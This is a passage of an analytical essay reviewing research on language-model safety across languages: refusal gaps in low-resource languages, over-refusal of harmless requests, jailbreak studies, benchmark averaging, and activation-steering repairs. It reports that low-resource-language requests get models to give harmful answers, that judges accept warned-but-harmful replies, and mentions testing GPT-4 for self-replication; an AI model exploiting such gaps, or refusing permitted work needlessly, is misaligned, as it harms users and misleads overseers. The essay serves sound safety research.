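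The other model erred in the opposite direction: its refusal rate for harmful requests was largely stable, but its over-refusal rose from 6.4 percent in English to between 13 and 24 percent in the other languages. A single safety score combining both kinds of error would have hidden this difference between the models. Neither result is strong evidence about the languages in Aziz and colleagues' lowest group, because Turkish has far more digital text than those languages (Shen and colleagues class it as high-resource).

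### How much depends on the model

Government AI institutes from several countries found smaller gaps in a joint test in which people checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. The requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. Reviewers in each language decided whether a response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On this measure, every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of English. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

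These results are compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues. Most of the ten languages have a lot of text online, and Aziz and colleagues' medium-resource group was only 9 points below their high-resource group. The measures also differ, because a safe but irrelevant response counted as unacceptable.

An average for low-resource languages can be misleading because models differ widely even within one language, such as Swahili. In the institutes' test, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, depending on the kind of harm. Aziz and colleagues found an even larger spread. Gemma-2-9B refused 86 percent of harmful requests in Swahili, about 12 points less than in English, while the other two models refused less than 40 percent. The amount of Swahili on the web can't fully explain these differences, because all the developers had access to the same web.

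A model can also seem safe in a language because it writes that language badly. In tests, small models that officially support only English gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) attributes this to their inability to write coherent text in low-resource languages. The institutes' reviewers likewise saw more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Improving such a model's Swahili without extending its safety training might make it more dangerous.

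High-resource languages tend to be safer than low-resource ones for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), which covers six models and ten languages. Premise 1 is mainly about plain requests.

The institutes' work also gives reason for caution about automated judges in general. Their AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15 percent. Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. Such errors make a model look safer than it is, and they are evidently not confined to low-resource languages.

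### The leading companies' models

Aziz and colleagues' models are small and about two years old, and most people use commercial ones. The largest comparison of commercial models is Zhang and colleagues' study, which covers 16 models from five developers, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions. The researchers ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They used MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages, collected ten answers to each, and had GPT-5.2 judge whether the answers were safe.

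| Model family | Configurations | Unsafe answers, across all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

Apart from Grok, these model families gave unsafe answers much less often than Aziz and colleagues' models did in low-resource languages, although the requests, languages and judges differ too much for a precise comparison. The GPT models followed the usual pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Grok showed the reverse pattern, giving unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali, averaged over its 16 configurations.

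The 22 configurations that did worst in English are not independent results, because the four DeepSeek configurations are one model and the 16 Grok configurations are four models. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, which is still a substantial minority. On a second test set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The language in which a model is least safe therefore depends partly on the test.

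Zhang and colleagues considered whether Grok looked safer in other languages only because it had not understood the requests. They found signs of this in 2.2 percent of its responses, and correcting for them changed the failure rate by less than 1 percent. Grok was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe in English than in any of the low-resource languages.

But this test had no control set of harmless requests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, and a model that refused those would have counted as safe. Grok may refuse more requests of every kind in Bengali, as Qwen did in Yoruba. The researchers read 300 pairs of answers themselves and typically found detailed compliance in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language, but over-refusal would produce the same pattern.

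Across the ten attempts at each request, models also switched between safe and unsafe answers more often in low-resource languages than in English. Testing each request only once will therefore miss some unsafe answers.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports much more alarming results for one commercial model. When tested in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English, but only 35 to 55 percent in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. Faruna wrote the requests directly in those languages, in styles their speakers might naturally use. The failures included all four kinds of harm tested.

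The size of this gap is very uncertain. With only 14 requests per language, a model that refuses 7 could plausibly have a true refusal rate anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages were presented as stories or as attempts to record local culture, so the language and the framing changed together. Faruna thinks language mattered most and mentions high refusal rates for similarly framed requests in English, but gives no figures.

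Faruna also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot". A refusal written entirely in Yoruba could have counted as compliance, which would exaggerate the gap. The program also treated very short answers as likely refusals, which could have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on MultiJail, and none of their Gemini configurations gave unsafe answers more than 11.8 percent of the time across all ten languages. MultiJail contains no West African languages, so both results can be right, but together they make it unwise to apply Faruna's percentages to low-resource languages in general.

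Anthropic's results are the clearest sign that the gap has narrowed in some languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of harmful requests, with minimal differences among Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It wrongly refused only 0.06 percent of harmless requests, so it didn't get this result by refusing everything. Aziz and colleagues class four of these languages as high-resource and three as medium-resource. Small open models also did fairly well in those two groups but much worse in low-resource languages, so the Mythos result is weak evidence about Yoruba or Khmer.

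Anthropic also compares models' accuracy in English and low-resource languages, and its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the first to include the gap. The gap measures ability rather than safety, since a model could answer exam questions equally well in two languages while refusing harmful requests in only one. When GPT-4 didn't refuse, its answers were often useless partly because it was bad at the language, so Souly and colleagues' result becomes less reassuring as models get better at these languages.

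We also can't assume that every new model is safer than the last. In July 2026, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless answers and very little over-refusal for Claude Opus 5. In September, it described the safety results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with those for Mythos 5. Overall results like these can't show whether safety differs between languages.

None of these tests reports a flagship model's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages, which is the measurement most needed to assess premise 1. For now, the premise holds in a weaker form: many models with safety training refuse far fewer harmful requests in at least some low-resource languages than in English. The large gaps are best documented in small open models. Commercial models mostly have lower failure rates, and whether they fail more often in low-resource languages or in English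 varies by model family.

This weaker form is probably enough for the argument about research methods, since fixing the failures doesn't change what the earlier tests missed. The fairness argument depends more on current rates. Neither argument can assume that low-resource languages are always the best place to look for failures, since a tester who ran MultiJail on Grok would have found more in English.

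## Why English-centered testing missed the problem

Premise 2 claims that English-centered testing missed the language failures, and that it did so because of an assumption the testers shared. The first claim needs narrowing, because English-centered testing can mean either testing only in English or translating English test items into other languages. Testing only in English could not have shown how a model responds in Bengali, but researchers found the problem by using translated test items. The 2023 study of GPT-4 used translated requests, and MultiJail, as Mustafa and Wu note, was also translated from English.

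Testers missed the problem because hardly anyone had looked at results from other languages, not because they had misread them. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presented XSafety as the first multilingual safety benchmark for language models, and it came out in October 2023, nearly seven months after GPT-4. Most of its items were translations too, though from a Chinese safety test.

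Harding's method suits errors that more research of the same kind wouldn't correct. If translating an existing test is research of the same kind, an ordinary empiricist can say that the field just hadn't finished its testing. But if translating the test means asking a new question, Harding's defenders can ask what kept people from raising it sooner.

### What safety researchers were studying

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also written the 2023 study of GPT-4, collected nearly 300 papers for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. The papers came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024, and all had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. The team recorded each paper's topic, the languages it covered and whether it named them. They discarded 28 percent as unrelated to the safety of language models, which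 left a little over 200. When two people labeled the same papers, their agreement averaged between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the question, where 1 is perfect.

In 2020, papers on English alone outnumbered all others by 5, and by 2024 they led by 83. Part of the increase comes from growth in the total number of papers. The lead would have widened this much if English-only papers had stayed at three quarters of the total while the total rose from 10 to 166. But Yong and colleagues report that English-only work accounted for a disproportionate part of the growth, though multilingual work grew as well.

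The survey's other figures don't depend on growth. English was studied nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. The imbalance was greatest in research on alignment and jailbreaks, where the failures turned up. Smaller languages mostly appeared in long lists of languages, and the only paper to cover Afrikaans covered about 30.

The choice of conferences probably makes the field look better than it is, since Yong and colleagues picked them for being more linguistically diverse than the main machine-learning conferences. The keyword filter may make the field look worse than it is, because a paper on detecting hate speech in Amharic might not use the word "safety" in its abstract.

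Other counts also show a focus on English. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies and judged that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. The other 189 were entirely or mainly about English. The search covered only publications in English, which Lucas and colleagues think makes 18 an overestimate of the field's coverage. It could as easily be an underestimate, since people who study Indonesian sometimes publish in Indonesian. The paper attributes some results for GPT-4 to GPT-5, so it is safer to rely on it only for the count. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English.

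Mustafa and Wu's contrast between 7 of 27 safety benchmarks and 9 of 10 ability benchmarks is harder to interpret. They reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. They gathered safety benchmarks broadly, including two in English only, but added the ability benchmarks as examples of methods that safety researchers could copy, and left out the many English-only tests of general ability. The counts therefore don't show that researchers who measure ability neglect these languages less overall.

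### The papers that never mention English

The survey's most relevant statistic for Harding's theory is that 50.6 percent of the English-only papers never mentioned the word "English". Every paper on another language, or on several, named the languages it studied. Yong and colleagues take this as a sign that English-centered research often proceeds under an "implicit assumption of universality".

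Failing to name English as the language studied resembles the assumptions that Harding describes. If the author, the reviewers and most of the readers all work on English, none of them has much reason to notice that a finding about refusals is only about refusals in English. Repeating the study in a second laboratory wouldn't expose the problem if that laboratory used English too. Only researchers who work on English can leave the language unnamed, since nobody could publish a study of Swahili as a study of "language".

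But silence is weak evidence of what people believe. A recipe written at sea level rarely gives the altitude, and readers can't tell whether the cook never thought about it or knew that cakes rise differently in the mountains but expected few readers there. The comparison with the other papers is also less informative than it looks, because a paper about Swahili has to mention Swahili to explain its subject.

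Yong and colleagues recorded whether each paper named the language it studied. A better test would be whether the papers that didn't name one drew conclusions about language models in general. In their introduction, Yong and colleagues also describe the papers that did name English as documenting the limitations of their language coverage. That is too generous, because an author can mention English once while describing the data and never suggest that results might differ in other languages. So the share of authors who overlooked the issue could be well below half or well above it.

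### How an average hides the worst language

Even when researchers test many languages, their summary can hide the worst results. Yong and colleagues showed this with the XSafety results. Wang and colleagues had given four models from 2023 2,800 test items in each of up to ten languages and measured the percentage of unsafe responses. Yong and colleagues converted these percentages to harmlessness scores (100 minus the percentage) and also reported each model's lowest score. The models are obsolete, but a summary can hide the worst results for any set of languages.

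| Model | English | Average | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.56 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.17 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 77.53 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.32 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

(Llama-2's average covers only the eight languages it supported.)

ChatGPT had the best average across the ten languages, but PaLM-2 had the best score in its weakest language. Each language makes up only a tenth of the average, so even a very low score in one has a limited effect. If ChatGPT had responded unsafely to every item in Bengali, its average would have fallen from 85.56 to 79.30, which is still higher than Llama-2's.

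Krasnodębska and colleagues' results show the same problem in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Across 12 European languages, it gave harmful answers to 10.25 percent of harmful requests on average. The rate was 0.60 percent in English and 34.55 percent in Latvian.

A model's worst score can also mislead, because it can only stay the same or fall as testers add languages. A developer who tests widely therefore looks worse than one who doesn't. The worst score is also unusually prone to error, since the lowest of ten imperfect measurements is likely to be one that came out too low. When Wang and colleagues had people check 2,000 of ChatGPT's responses in eight languages, their automated judge was right 94.8 percent of the time in English but only 86.2 percent in Hindi, where it rated 13.6 percent of the responses unsafe and the human reviewers rated 9.3 percent unsafe. Yong and colleagues recommend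 reporting the worst score alongside the average, which at least lets readers see both.

Averaging can't explain why the failures went unnoticed before October 2023, though, because results have to be collected before an average can obscure them. Wang and colleagues also reported the unsafe rate for every model in every language it supported. Their conclusion that ChatGPT performed best of the four models might still have misled someone writing in Bengali, since ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 37.4 percent of the Bengali items, compared with 21.9 percent for PaLM-2.

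Most benchmark designers report results by language, not only averages. Mustafa and Wu scored the safety benchmarks on nine criteria, and breaking results down by language got the highest average, 1.44 out of 2. Two raters agreed only moderately when they scored the same benchmarks, so small differences between criteria mean little. Mustafa and Wu complain that researchers often report the separate results without analyzing the differences.

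### What developers knew before the finding

A rival explanation, which needs no hidden assumption, is that developers knew they had barely tested their safety measures in other languages but had more urgent things to do.

OpenAI's documents from March 2023 support this fairly well. OpenAI admitted the gap in a footnote. In the conclusion of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it also listed steps it was taking and encouraged other developers to take, including testing safety measures "on datasets in multiple languages".

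OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as biological risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare to test the model. It also acknowledged that these people typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks. It added that its way of finding them probably favored the risks already "top of mind" among academics and AI companies. Standpoint theorists similarly argue that people's social positions influence which problems they notice and how they interpret them.

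The weakness of language models outside English was also publicly known. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *New report highlights the shortcomings of large language models*, introduced a study of the models that companies claim can analyze text in many languages. The study was also announced on the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list, with a promise of guidance on closing the gap between how well companies can moderate content in English and in the world's other 7,000 languages. *AI's language gap* (2023), an Axios news article published a month before the finding, reported that ChatGPT made up words and produced gibberish in many underrepresented languages.

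These writers were concerned with the quality of models' output and how well models can analyze other people's text, not with whether a chatbot would refuse a harmful request in Zulu. Someone who had read about the gibberish might even have guessed that the answers would be useless to an attacker. But after that much publicity, developers are unlikely to have forgotten about other languages.

A company preparing a launch could reasonably leave this gap in its testing. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and its experts were investigating whether the model could help people with weapons and cyberattacks. A test that a company skipped was one of a great many possible tests at the time, even if it looks obvious once someone else has run it and found a fault.

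There was also some reason to expect refusals to carry over to other languages. OpenAI had some evidence that they would, and Wang and colleagues found that safety training in English generalized to some extent. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 1.0 percent of the English items and to an average of 15.9 percent in the other nine languages. The gap is large, but the model still responded safely most of the time in those languages.

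Testing the most dangerous subjects in many languages is also difficult. The Frontier Model Forum points out that tests on biological or chemical weapons require both subject expertise and native fluency, and that export controls can restrict who sees the questions. It suggests testing a few priority languages in full and setting a minimum standard for low-resource ones, because nobody can cover all 7,000 languages in depth.

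A limitation that a developer has stated in print is a known gap, not an invisible assumption, and stating it can help outsiders find the fault. Wang and colleagues cited OpenAI's report when they wrote that most safety research had focused on English, and they asked whether requests in other languages could get past training done mainly in English. They and other groups had results less than a year after ChatGPT came out, whereas the kind of error Harding describes can last for decades.

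### Stating a limitation without investigating it

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that a community may state a limitation without treating it as a question. Many scientific papers end with a list of limitations that nobody follows up. Treating a limitation as a question means assigning someone to answer it and being prepared to change a decision because of the answer.

OpenAI did let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test early versions of GPT-4 for another uncertain risk, that the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI called this risk speculative, and the group found the model ineffective at doing so. OpenAI addressed refusals in other languages with a footnote and a recommendation, and that weakness turned out to be real. The difference is defensible, since a model that could spread by itself might do far more damage than one that refuses unevenly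 across languages. But it also fits OpenAI's own remark about which risks its recruiting favored.

In the footnote, OpenAI also gave an example of what might go wrong in other languages, which was that the system might mistakenly classify text as hateful when it isn't hateful in another culture. That would be too much caution, but a few months later researchers found the opposite failure, with GPT-4 answering requests it should have refused. OpenAI knew it hadn't tested this, yet its example suggests it may have been expecting the wrong kind of mistake. This is probably the best evidence of an unexamined assumption in the documents, but it is only one example in a footnote. The example wasn't wrong either, since some models do refuse far more harmless requests in low-resource languages.

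Wang and colleagues translated their items with Google Translate and had professional translators proofread them twice, which cost $3,000. OpenAI could easily have paid for a test like that, so the gap must exist because the test was a low priority, not because money was short.

Developers may have given a cheap test low priority because they assumed that refusals carry over to other languages and so expected it to find little. Or they may have thought that a failure in those languages wouldn't matter much. That is a judgment about whose safety counts, and standpoint theorists would expect people at the center to get it wrong. It's also possible that developers chose other cheap tests for no particular reason, in which case there is nothing for standpoint theory to explain.

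Evidence since the finding favors the rival explanation. By the end of 2023, several groups had shown publicly that refusals learned in English don't reliably carry over to other languages. If a hidden assumption had been the main obstacle, practice should have changed quickly once the assumption was exposed. Yet English-only papers reached their lead of 83 in 2024. Researchers had probably begun some of those papers before the finding, but developers were also slow to change. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but the developers of only 5 reported safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Others may have done the work without reporting it.

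*Translating Safety*, a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, still describes safety efforts as focused mainly on English. The Frontier Model Forum made much the same assessment in July 2026, nearly three years after the finding. People who know about a fault and leave it in place lack a motive or the means to fix it, rather than insight into it.

Career incentives may partly explain the focus on English. Yong and colleagues found in their survey that papers on a single non-English language were 46 percent more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops, which are usually less prestigious than the main conferences. They suspect that such work has a harder time getting into the conferences. If so, young researchers who need a strong publication record have a reason to work on English, even if they are convinced that other languages matter.

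Some institutions have since begun to study the gap. The government institutes ran their joint test in ten languages to see whether the results varied by language, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognize the need for evaluations in underrepresented languages. Peppin and colleagues want developers to report how well their models perform in each language, and researchers to check published reports for languages that have no safety measures.

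Premise 2 is most plausible if the shared assumption was about priorities, with people in the field broadly agreeing on what deserved testing and giving refusals in other languages low priority. A researcher who started from the situation of Hausa speakers would probably have given those refusals higher priority, and might have tested them before GPT-4 was released. But a manager could have achieved the same result by requiring a safety test in every language the company offered its product in.

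## Whether the failure is general or confined to certain languages

Premise 3 claims that the safety failures in low-resource languages are general. If so, the same failure should appear with other kinds of unfamiliar input, and a fix for one kind should help with others, perhaps even in English. If the failures are confined to certain languages, each neglected language needs its own safety examples, and a fix in one does not help the others.

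The fault could also fall between these two readings, affecting every language that is rare in the training data and nothing else. A researcher who works only on English could then still ignore it. Most of the evidence comes from comparing languages, so it can rule out the narrowest reading more easily than it can establish the widest one.

### Mismatched generalization

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) credits Alexander Wei and colleagues with identifying two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a request sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization, and Yong and colleagues place their GPT-4 result in this class. Because safety data is much scarcer than pretraining text, the model tends to learn patterns peculiar to the safety examples instead of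 the rule behind them, so it can answer some harmful requests that it hasn't learned to refuse.

Researchers have also exposed mismatched generalization with other unfamiliar inputs, including some that have nothing to do with marginalized people. This gives premise 3 some support, but failures in the same class can have different causes. To find out whether the language failures share a cause with the others, researchers have to look inside the model or check whether one repair fixes both.

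### Three possible causes

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may not have understood it. It may also have understood the request well enough but not internally represented it as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmful and answered anyway.

These causes have different implications for premise 3. A model that can't follow Khmer needs more Khmer text, and we shouldn't expect safety training to make up for that. But if the model represents the harm and doesn't act on it, the link between recognizing harm and refusing is weak, and safety training is supposed to build that link.

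Small models often don't understand requests in lower-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could recover the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) recovered 99.2 percent of the goals in English, but only 10 to 48 percent in four lower-resource languages. They also gave harmful answers less often in those languages, at 52.7 percent compared with 64.3 percent in English. Their refusal rate stayed near 25 percent while the share of failed or unusable responses rose from 8.2 to 22.0 percent, so the drop in harmful answers wasn't due to more refusals. Larger models recovered 60 to 95 percent of the goals, so a lack of understanding explains less of their behavior.

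Off-topic answers are a less reliable sign that a model has not understood a request. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested three models in English and five Indian languages and found many responses that were neither refusals nor harmful. For example, one model answered a harmful request in Kannada with a remark about silk and sandalwood. Shukla and colleagues take the number of such responses as a sign that safety breaks down outside English. But by their averages, these made up 56 percent of responses in English and 50 percent in Hindi, so something other than the language must produce many of them.

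Failure to understand the request also can't explain a harmful answer that fits it, because the model has to understand the request at least roughly to give one. GPT-4 gave such answers to about a fifth of Shen and colleagues' requests in low-resource languages.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can sometimes see in that reasoning that it recognized the harm. *ACTR* (2026) describes models that recognized a risk while reasoning in English and then gave an unsafe answer in the user's language. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer, so evidence from the model's internal state is also useful.

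### Measuring harmfulness inside the model

Aziz and colleagues looked for that evidence in the same three models whose refusal rates they had measured in 23 languages. As a model processes a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Aziz and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests, averaged those for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is an arrow v that points from the harmless requests toward the harmful ones. They call it the harmfulness direction, and use it to give every request x a harmfulness score:

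s(x) = h · v

Here h is the request's activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, so a request further in the harmful direction scores higher.

They calculated the direction v from the ten high-resource languages, then removed it from the models' activations. At the middle layers, refusals of harmful requests in those languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15 percent in Gemma and Llama. So the models' refusals depend on this direction rather than merely correlating with it.

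Next, they scored requests in the other languages with the same direction. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were well above chance. Some of the high values came from languages in which the model rarely refused.

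In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource languages.

An invented example shows how a model could separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly and still fail to refuse. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Harmful requests in English average 3, two standard deviations above the threshold, so the model refuses 97.7 percent of them. Harmful requests in a low-resource language average 1.5, one standard deviation below the threshold, so the model refuses only 15.9 percent. Harmless requests in that language average −0.5. A random harmful request in that language still outscores a random harmless one 99.8 percent of the time, so the scores contain almost all the information needed to refuse correctly, but the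 threshold is in the wrong place for that language.

If the harmful requests had also averaged −0.5, no threshold could have separated them from the harmless ones, which would mean the model had failed to represent the harm at all.

Real models don't have a single sharp threshold, but Aziz and colleagues found behavior that resembles the example. When they added increasing amounts of the harmfulness direction to Qwen's activations, the model began to refuse in low-resource languages too, though reaching the highest refusal rate took a larger amount in those languages than in high-resource ones.

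Some of the separation in Khmer or Yoruba could come from differences in topic and style rather than harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The harmless ones were everyday instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. Aziz and colleagues also tested classifiers based on these scores on harmful requests from MultiJail and IndoSafety. The best Gemma classifiers averaged at least 90 percent accuracy across harmful and harmless requests, but the harmless requests again came from Alpaca. A harder test would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as OpenAI did when it checked GPT-4 for over-refusal.

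### Recalibrating with a few examples

In the invented example, moving the threshold to 0.5 would fix most of the problem. The model would then refuse 97.7 percent of the harmful requests in the low-resource language and only 2.3 percent of the harmless ones.

Nobody can directly change the threshold in a real model, so Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that decides when to intervene. They trained it on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten harmfulness directions instead of one, then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the language whose failures they wanted to fix. If the classifier labels a new request harmful, the program adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activation. Otherwise, it removes the direction. The model itself gets no further training.

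The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 64 examples in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came before the classifier had seen any examples in the language. This does not fit well with the idea that each language needs its own safety data. Llama fits that idea better, since it got worse until the classifier had some examples.

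Examples from one low-resource language often worked for another too. Aziz and colleagues measured this with F1, an accuracy score on which 1 is perfect. Gemma's classifier averaged 0.912 when its examples came from the language it was tested on and 0.908 when they came from a different one. Qwen's figures were 0.843 and 0.792. Llama's fell the most, from 0.804 to 0.628. Examples from a related language didn't reliably work better than examples from an unrelated one, but six languages are too few to settle that.

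On average, the repair closed a little under two fifths of the gap with high-resource languages. It raised the difference between the two refusal rates from 34.0 to 54.5 points, compared with 86.8 points for the unmodified models in high-resource languages.

The remaining failures differ by model. In Gemma, the classifier had labeled 94 percent of the harmful requests that still got through as harmless, so a better classifier might catch them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68 percent as harmful and the program had added the harmfulness direction, but Qwen still didn't refuse. In Amharic this happened with 52 percent of all the harmful requests. A misplaced threshold can't explain these cases. The judge counted a garbled reply as a failure to refuse, so perhaps Qwen's Amharic is too poor for it to write a recognizable refusal.

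Aziz and colleagues have good evidence that these models often represent harm without acting on it, but not that this is the models' only problem. Larger models may work differently.

### A study that found little of the English signal

Another 2026 study, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues), appears to contradict them. It examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and two of its main models were the same versions of Qwen and Llama. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then rewrote the questions as people in their communities would naturally put them.

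Oppong and colleagues also subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They did this once in English and once in each African language, and then asked how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language. If r is the English difference and q is the difference in, say, Hausa, the retained share is

(r · q) / (r · r) × 100 percent

A language with the same difference as English would score 100 percent. Nearly all results were below 10 percent, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 percent. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training doesn't reliably transfer to these languages in the model's internal representations.

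Aziz and colleagues asked whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones in the same language, while Oppong and colleagues asked whether the difference is as large as in English. Suppose harmless English requests in the invented example also average −0.5. The difference is then 3.5 in English and 2 in the low-resource language, so the retained share along this direction is only 57 percent, even though separation is almost perfect. The signal in a language can therefore be much weaker than in English and still be strong enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

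But this explanation can't account for the lowest results. With the same spread of scores, a retained share of 10 percent would mean that a harmful request outscores a harmless one only 69 percent of the time. A negative share would mean that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. The studies share four combinations of model and language. Oppong and colleagues found a negative share for the translated questions in three of them, while Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in all four. The results conflict on these combinations, unless the way the teams set up their tests explains the difference.

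The choice of prompts probably explains much of it. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their English prompts from one dataset, their harmful questions from another, and their safe prompts in the African languages from several more. The safe Twi prompts came from a collection of translated sentences. The difference between harmful and safe prompts in Twi therefore includes every difference between those collections, and there is no reason to expect it to align with the English difference. The teams also read some of the activations at different layers, and Aziz and colleagues used a direction drawn from ten languages instead of English alone.

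A comparison with French would help, because Qwen and Llama refuse most harmful requests in French. If French also retained only 10 percent of the English difference under Oppong and colleagues' procedure, a low share would be weak evidence about safety.

The same mismatch may have produced another of their results. The translated and rewritten questions gave almost identical differences, with a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Oppong and colleagues infer that models represent the concepts in both versions, but that the concepts don't reach the safety mechanism. This is close to Aziz and colleagues' view. However, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the same safe prompts from both versions. If a contrast in style dominated the results, the two differences would be similar whether or not the model represented the concepts in either version.

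The native speakers' notes on the models' answers give more reason to suspect that the models simply did not understand. Qwen answered one Twi question in French, saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Some Amharic output consisted of strings that aren't words. Oppong and colleagues present one Swahili exchange as a clear case of a model understanding a harmful request and complying, but they note beside it that the model had limited understanding of one version and failed to understand the other. Even people who speak the language can find it hard to tell whether a model misunderstood a request or understood it and failed to refuse.

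Oppong and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and call for experiments that intervene on the activations. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports such an experiment. Adding the English refusal direction to a model's activations cut its compliance with harmful requests from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir, and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The English direction therefore affects refusals in all three languages, which is more than a retained share near zero would suggest. Like Aziz and colleagues' repair, though, it left many harmful requests unrefused, in this case in Bashkir and Tajik.

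### More safety data in the language

If the failure is confined to certain languages, training on safety examples in those languages should fix it. Shen and colleagues tested this with the version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training. They translated a set of safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, so that every language had the same amount. They trained one version of the model only to imitate the safe answers. For another, they followed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on all ten languages. They also tested Meta's own chat version, whose training data is not public. The table shows harmful answers as a share of harmful answers and proper refusals combined.

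| Version of Llama-2-7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Imitation of safe answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, there was almost no gap in safety between high-resource and low-resource languages. Safety training created the gap by helping high-resource languages more, even when both groups had equal amounts of data. Training on a single low-resource language didn't improve safety in that language either, contrary to the simplest prediction of the view that the failure is confined to certain languages.

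Reinforcement learning made the problem worse, and Shen and colleagues traced this to the reward model. Given a safe and a harmful answer, it scored the safe one higher 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent of the time in low-resource ones. The low-resource result is no better than chance, so the reward model gave no useful training signal about safety in those languages.

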